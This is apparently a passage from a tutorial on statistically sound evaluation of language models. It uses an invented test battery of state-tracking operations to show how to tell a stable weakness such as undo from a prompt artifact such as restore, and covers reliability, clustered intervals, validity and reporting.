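Each operation's score is its true success rate plus chance error. Two replicates can share the true rates but not the chance errors, so their scores won't correlate perfectly even if the true profile is identical. The reliability of a profile is the share of the variance between operations that comes from true differences:

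reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

For two replicates of equal size with the same true profile, the expected correlation is roughly equal to the reliability. More generally,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the first profile × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true success rate is 60% for swap, undo and restore, and 90% for the other nine operations. The variance of the true rates is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.3², or about 0.017, and the average error variance is 0.1275 divided by the number of items per operation.

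| Fresh items per operation | Expected correlation between two replicates with the same true profile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

With one item per operation, as in the first run, two replicates would correlate at only about 0.12 even though three operations are 30 points worse. A low correlation between two runs this small is therefore almost no evidence against the weakness in those operations.

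With 30 items per operation, an observed correlation of 0.6 between the original wording and a new one corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. This correction is rough, because twelve operations are too few to measure a correlation well. When the expected value is 0.8, results between about 0.4 and 0.9 are unsurprising. An observed 0.6 is therefore not enough to conclude that the wording changed the profile. The gaps specified in the plan are a better basis for judging that.

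The tester can also measure the limit directly by running two replicates with fresh items in the original wording. The correlation between them shows how much agreement is possible when the wording stays the same. Hou and colleagues' correlations for ranking models allow a similar comparison, at 0.821 between sets of items and 0.674 between wordings. If the formula applies to their measure, the true correlation between wordings was about 0.82, so a good part of the apparent effect of wording was noise from the small sets of items.

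## Reaching a verdict on the worked example

The tester now runs the planned replication, using invented data like the rest of the example. The tester writes ten new items for each of the twelve operations, words each item in five ways, and runs each prompt twice, which produces 1,200 replies.

| Operation | Command list (original) | Story | Code | One step per line | Running text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
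| Nine operations that first passed | 166/180 | 164/180 | 167/180 | 165/180 | 166/180 | 92% |
| Swap | 18/20 | 19/20 | 18/20 | 18/20 | 18/20 | 91% |
| Undo | 8/20 | 9/20 | 7/20 | 9/20 | 8/20 | 41% |
| Restore | 3/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 18/20 | 75% |

The model copied out an unchanged state correctly at least 19 times in 20 in every wording, so all five wordings count.

Swap stays within 4 points of the comparison level in every wording, so under the rule its first failure counts as chance. A model with a 91% success rate fails about one item in eleven. The first swap item may also have been unusually hard, and the rule can't be used to tell that apart from an unlucky reply. Running that item ten more times would show which it was.

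Restore scores 77 points below the comparison level in the original wording and less than 7 points below it in the others, so the low score is a prompt artifact. Hard items can't explain the difference, because the same ten items appear in every wording. The original prompt contains lines such as "Checkpoint: set blue to 3." The reference program saves the state before that change, but 16 of the 17 wrong replies would be right if it saved the state afterwards. The other four wordings make saving a separate instruction. The copying control couldn't reveal this problem, since its items contain no checkpoints.

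The model scores 46 to 58 points below the comparison level on undo in all five wordings, so undo counts as a stable weakness under the rule. The model got 19 out of 20 on the short control with a single undo, which suggests it understands the word. With a higher output limit and a more tolerant scoring script, it scores 43% on undo and averages 93% on the nine other operations, so the answer protocol's limit and scoring don't explain the gap.

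These results also rule out the idea that the model generally loses old values. Swap and restore need old values too, and the model gets about 90% of those items right when the instructions are clear.

### A hundred replies from ten items

The undo score of 41% comes from 100 replies, ten for each item and two for each wording of it. The 95% interval would be about 31% to 51% if the replies were independent, but the items differ greatly. The model got 10, 9, 9, 7, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 replies right out of ten on the ten items.

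The tester should average the replies to each item and then treat the ten averages as the sample. Their standard deviation is 42 points, so the standard error is 42/√10, or about 13 points. With only ten items, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96. The interval is 41% plus or minus 30 points, or 11% to 71%.

According to Zhou and colleagues, clustering makes the variance of a score 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent replies, where m is the number of replies per item and ρ is the intraclass correlation. Here m is 10 and ρ is about 0.64, so the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.64 ≈ 6.8, and the 100 replies provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. Real tests can be just as clustered. Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

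The upper end of the undo interval, 71%, is well below 92%. However, the claim is that the gap is at least 25 points, and the measured gap is 51 points, plus or minus about 30. The verdict stands because the decision rule uses the measured gap, but the true gap could be slightly less than 25 points.

All five wordings use the same ten items, so their agreement doesn't settle this. If the tester happened to write six unusually hard undo items, the score would be low in every wording. We can roughly estimate how likely that is by treating each item as one the model always passes or always fails. If the true success rate were 92%, a set of ten would include at least six hard items only about once in 24,000 attempts. If it were 67%, exactly 25 points below the comparison level, this would happen about 7% of the time.

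The margins below assume that new items vary as much as these ten.

| Undo items, each in five wordings | Samples per prompt | Replies | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50 | ±31 points |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | ±30 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | – | ±29 points |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | ±20 points |
| 30 | 1 | 150 | ±16 points |
| 100 | 1 | 500 | ±9 points |

The second sample reduced the margin by about one point. Testing 20 items with one sample each would have required the same number of replies, and the same 51-point gap would have been clearly larger than 25.

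### When to fit a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates the success rates of operations, wordings and items together. It assumes that the operations are somewhat similar, so it moves estimates based on few items towards the average, an adjustment called partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) credits HiBayES, a framework for fitting such models to evaluation results, with better-calibrated uncertainty than conventional methods. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts HiBayES with Miller's method, which corrects the standard error for clustering but doesn't model each level separately.

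The extra work is worthwhile when the tester wants many estimates from little data, such as a separate success rate for every operation in every wording, or a comparison of eight models that answered different numbers of items. For one operation named in advance, averaging by item is enough, and a reader can check the calculation by hand.

Partial pooling can also hide the weakness the tester is looking for. The twelve operations average 86%. Suppose the tester sets the model so that operations typically differ from that average by 10 points, and the undo score has a standard error of 13. The measured score then gets a weight of 10² / (10² + 13²), or 0.37, and the estimate for undo moves from 41% to about 69%. That would be sensible if undo were one of twelve similar operations, but the tester had a reason to suspect undo before collecting the data, so undo should have its own term in the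 model.

### An undecided result

Suppose instead that undo scores 8, 9, 7, 14 and 14 out of 20 on the five wordings. The gap is at least 46 points in the first three wordings and about 22 in the other two. Only three wordings reach the 25-point threshold, and none has a gap below 10, so the result is "undecided", even though the average gap is 40 points.

With 20 replies per wording, each reply moves the score by 5 points, so one more wrong reply in either of the last two wordings would have changed the verdict to "stable weakness". The rule is coarse at this sample size, but that doesn't justify rerunning a wording until another reply fails. The tester should report all five gaps and say that undo scored lower in every wording, by an amount that seemed to depend on the wording.

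If the tester wants a firmer answer, they can write more items and analyse them together with the first ten. Before seeing the new results, they should choose a stopping rule, such as stopping once the margin reaches 15 points, so that they don't stop as soon as they like the verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* describes software that applies such a rule automatically by monitoring the width of Bayesian intervals.

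### How far the verdict reaches

The verdict holds only under the conditions in the claim, which include items with three coloured cells. To make a claim about undoing in general, the tester needs evidence from other tests. Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of different abilities. The tester could ask the model to follow a document through a series of edits and undo commands, and give it a general knowledge quiz. A poor score on the document task and a normal one on the quiz would support a broader claim. If the model undid 90% of the edits, the weakness would seem to be specific to the battery.

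The document test should use its own answer format and scoring script, preferably written by someone else. Otherwise the two tests might agree because they share a mistake.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These figures are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers (0.524 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa).

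Under the review's definitions, a test has convergent validity if it correlates with tests of similar phenomena, and discriminant validity if it correlates only with those. The second requirement is too strict for language models, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, including one on tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and 0.48 after controlling for model size.

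A correlation of 0.6 between the undo items and another test of undoing would therefore be unimpressive, since two arbitrary tasks from that set correlate about as well. The correlation has to be clearly higher than the one between the undo items and unrelated tests. Such differences occur in Kearns's data, where two tasks about recalling attributes from lists correlated at 0.93, while judging sentences about sport and working out who was lying correlated at 0.11. All 19 tasks were multiple choice and scored the same way, which may have raised the correlations in general.

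Measuring these correlations takes many models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.8, too wide to tell a related test from an unrelated one. Hou and colleagues had this problem when they compared 18 models' scores with an outside benchmark.

### Whether "tracking" is the right word

A model can give the correct final state without keeping a record of it along the way. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity, and found none in the models they examined. In CodeLlama-13B, probes detected whether an object was in the box the question asked about with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is 50%). Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%).

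The probes could detect only linear patterns, so the model might store the full state in a form they missed. The other tests provide stronger evidence because they changed the model's internal activity and measured the effect on its answers. The researchers also wrote 300 items for each of three situations where the tag that suppresses removed objects should cause mistakes.

| Situation | Predicted mistake, CodeLlama-13B | Predicted mistake, Llama-3.1-70B |
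|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| The same kind of object in two boxes, removed from one | 56% | 27% |
| Removing an object, then putting it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 73% of CodeLlama's failures with two identical objects, but in only 24% of its failures with objects put back later. The tag clearly influences the answers, although it doesn't explain every failure. The first situation provides the weakest evidence, because "remove the hat from Box 0" is a confusing instruction when the hat is in Box 3. The larger model rarely made the predicted mistake in the last situation, so the finding doesn't apply equally to all models.

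The prompt may have mattered here too. Llama-3.1-70B got 28.8% of items with one relevant operation right when it had to continue the text, as in most of these experiments, but 91.5% when the prompt included two worked examples that covered all the boxes. Part of the difference probably comes from empty boxes, since "Box 1 contains the" is hard to complete when the answer is "nothing". The researchers excluded empty boxes from most of their internal tests, but the mechanism they found might matter less with a better prompt.

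If "tracking" means updating a record after every operation, this study is evidence against it in three older open models answering without written steps. The word is still accurate for a model with high enough scores if it only means reliably giving the right final state. Because the scores alone can't show how a model reaches that state, a report on the battery should define "tracking" or just say that the model "gives the correct final state".

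The study suggests a possible reason for the undo failures. "Undo the last change" doesn't name a cell, so a model that looks for mentions of blue at the end could miss it. The tester could check this with new items that say "undo the last change to blue". But restoring a checkpoint doesn't name a cell either, and the model usually gets that right when the wording is clear, which is already some evidence against this explanation.

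### Writing up the results

After the first run, the tester could write:

Model X attempted one item for each of twelve operations, failing swap, undo and restore and passing the other nine. One item per operation is too few to tell a weakness from bad luck. All items used the same wording, with reasoning off and one line of output. The three failures are leads for further testing.

After three runs with fresh items in the original wording, the results might read:

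Model X solved 0 of 3 undo items, 0 of 3 restore items and 2 of 3 swap items. It solved 25 of 27 items on the other nine operations. A score of 0 out of 3 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 71%. These runs did not test whether the wording or the answer protocol caused the failures.

At this stage undo and restore look identical, although one is a weakness and the other an artifact. After the full replication, the tester can separate them:

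Model X (version 2026-09-01, tested 21–27 September 2026) solved 41% of undo items of depth four (95% interval 11% to 71%, calculated across ten items). It averaged 92% on nine comparison operations. Reasoning was off, the temperature was 1, and the model had one line for its answer. The gap between undo and the comparison operations was at least 46 points in each of five wordings, which meets the preregistered rule for a stable weakness. The model solved 19 of 20 short items with a single undo. It scored 91% on swap, so its earlier failure on that operation counts as chance. On restore, it scored 15% in the original wording, where the checkpoint instruction was ambiguous, and 90% in the other four. These results do not cover other depths, other versions or answers with written steps.

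The write-up has to explain how the tester calculated the interval, because Messing found that the method can change the conclusions readers draw from a leaderboard. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and in the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

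A tester should publish:

- the plan, its date, any later amendments and any trial runs
- every prompt, the item generator, the reference program and the scoring script
- every raw reply, with the model identifier, date, settings and the reason the reply ended
- a table with one row per reply, giving its item, wording, sample number, score and type of error
- the number of items beside the number of replies
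- results for all twelve operations and all five wordings, including controls and exclusions

The table matters most to anyone who wants to check the analysis, because tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, need scores for individual items, which can't be recovered from an average. Future models may be trained on the published items, so the next replication should use new ones from the generator.
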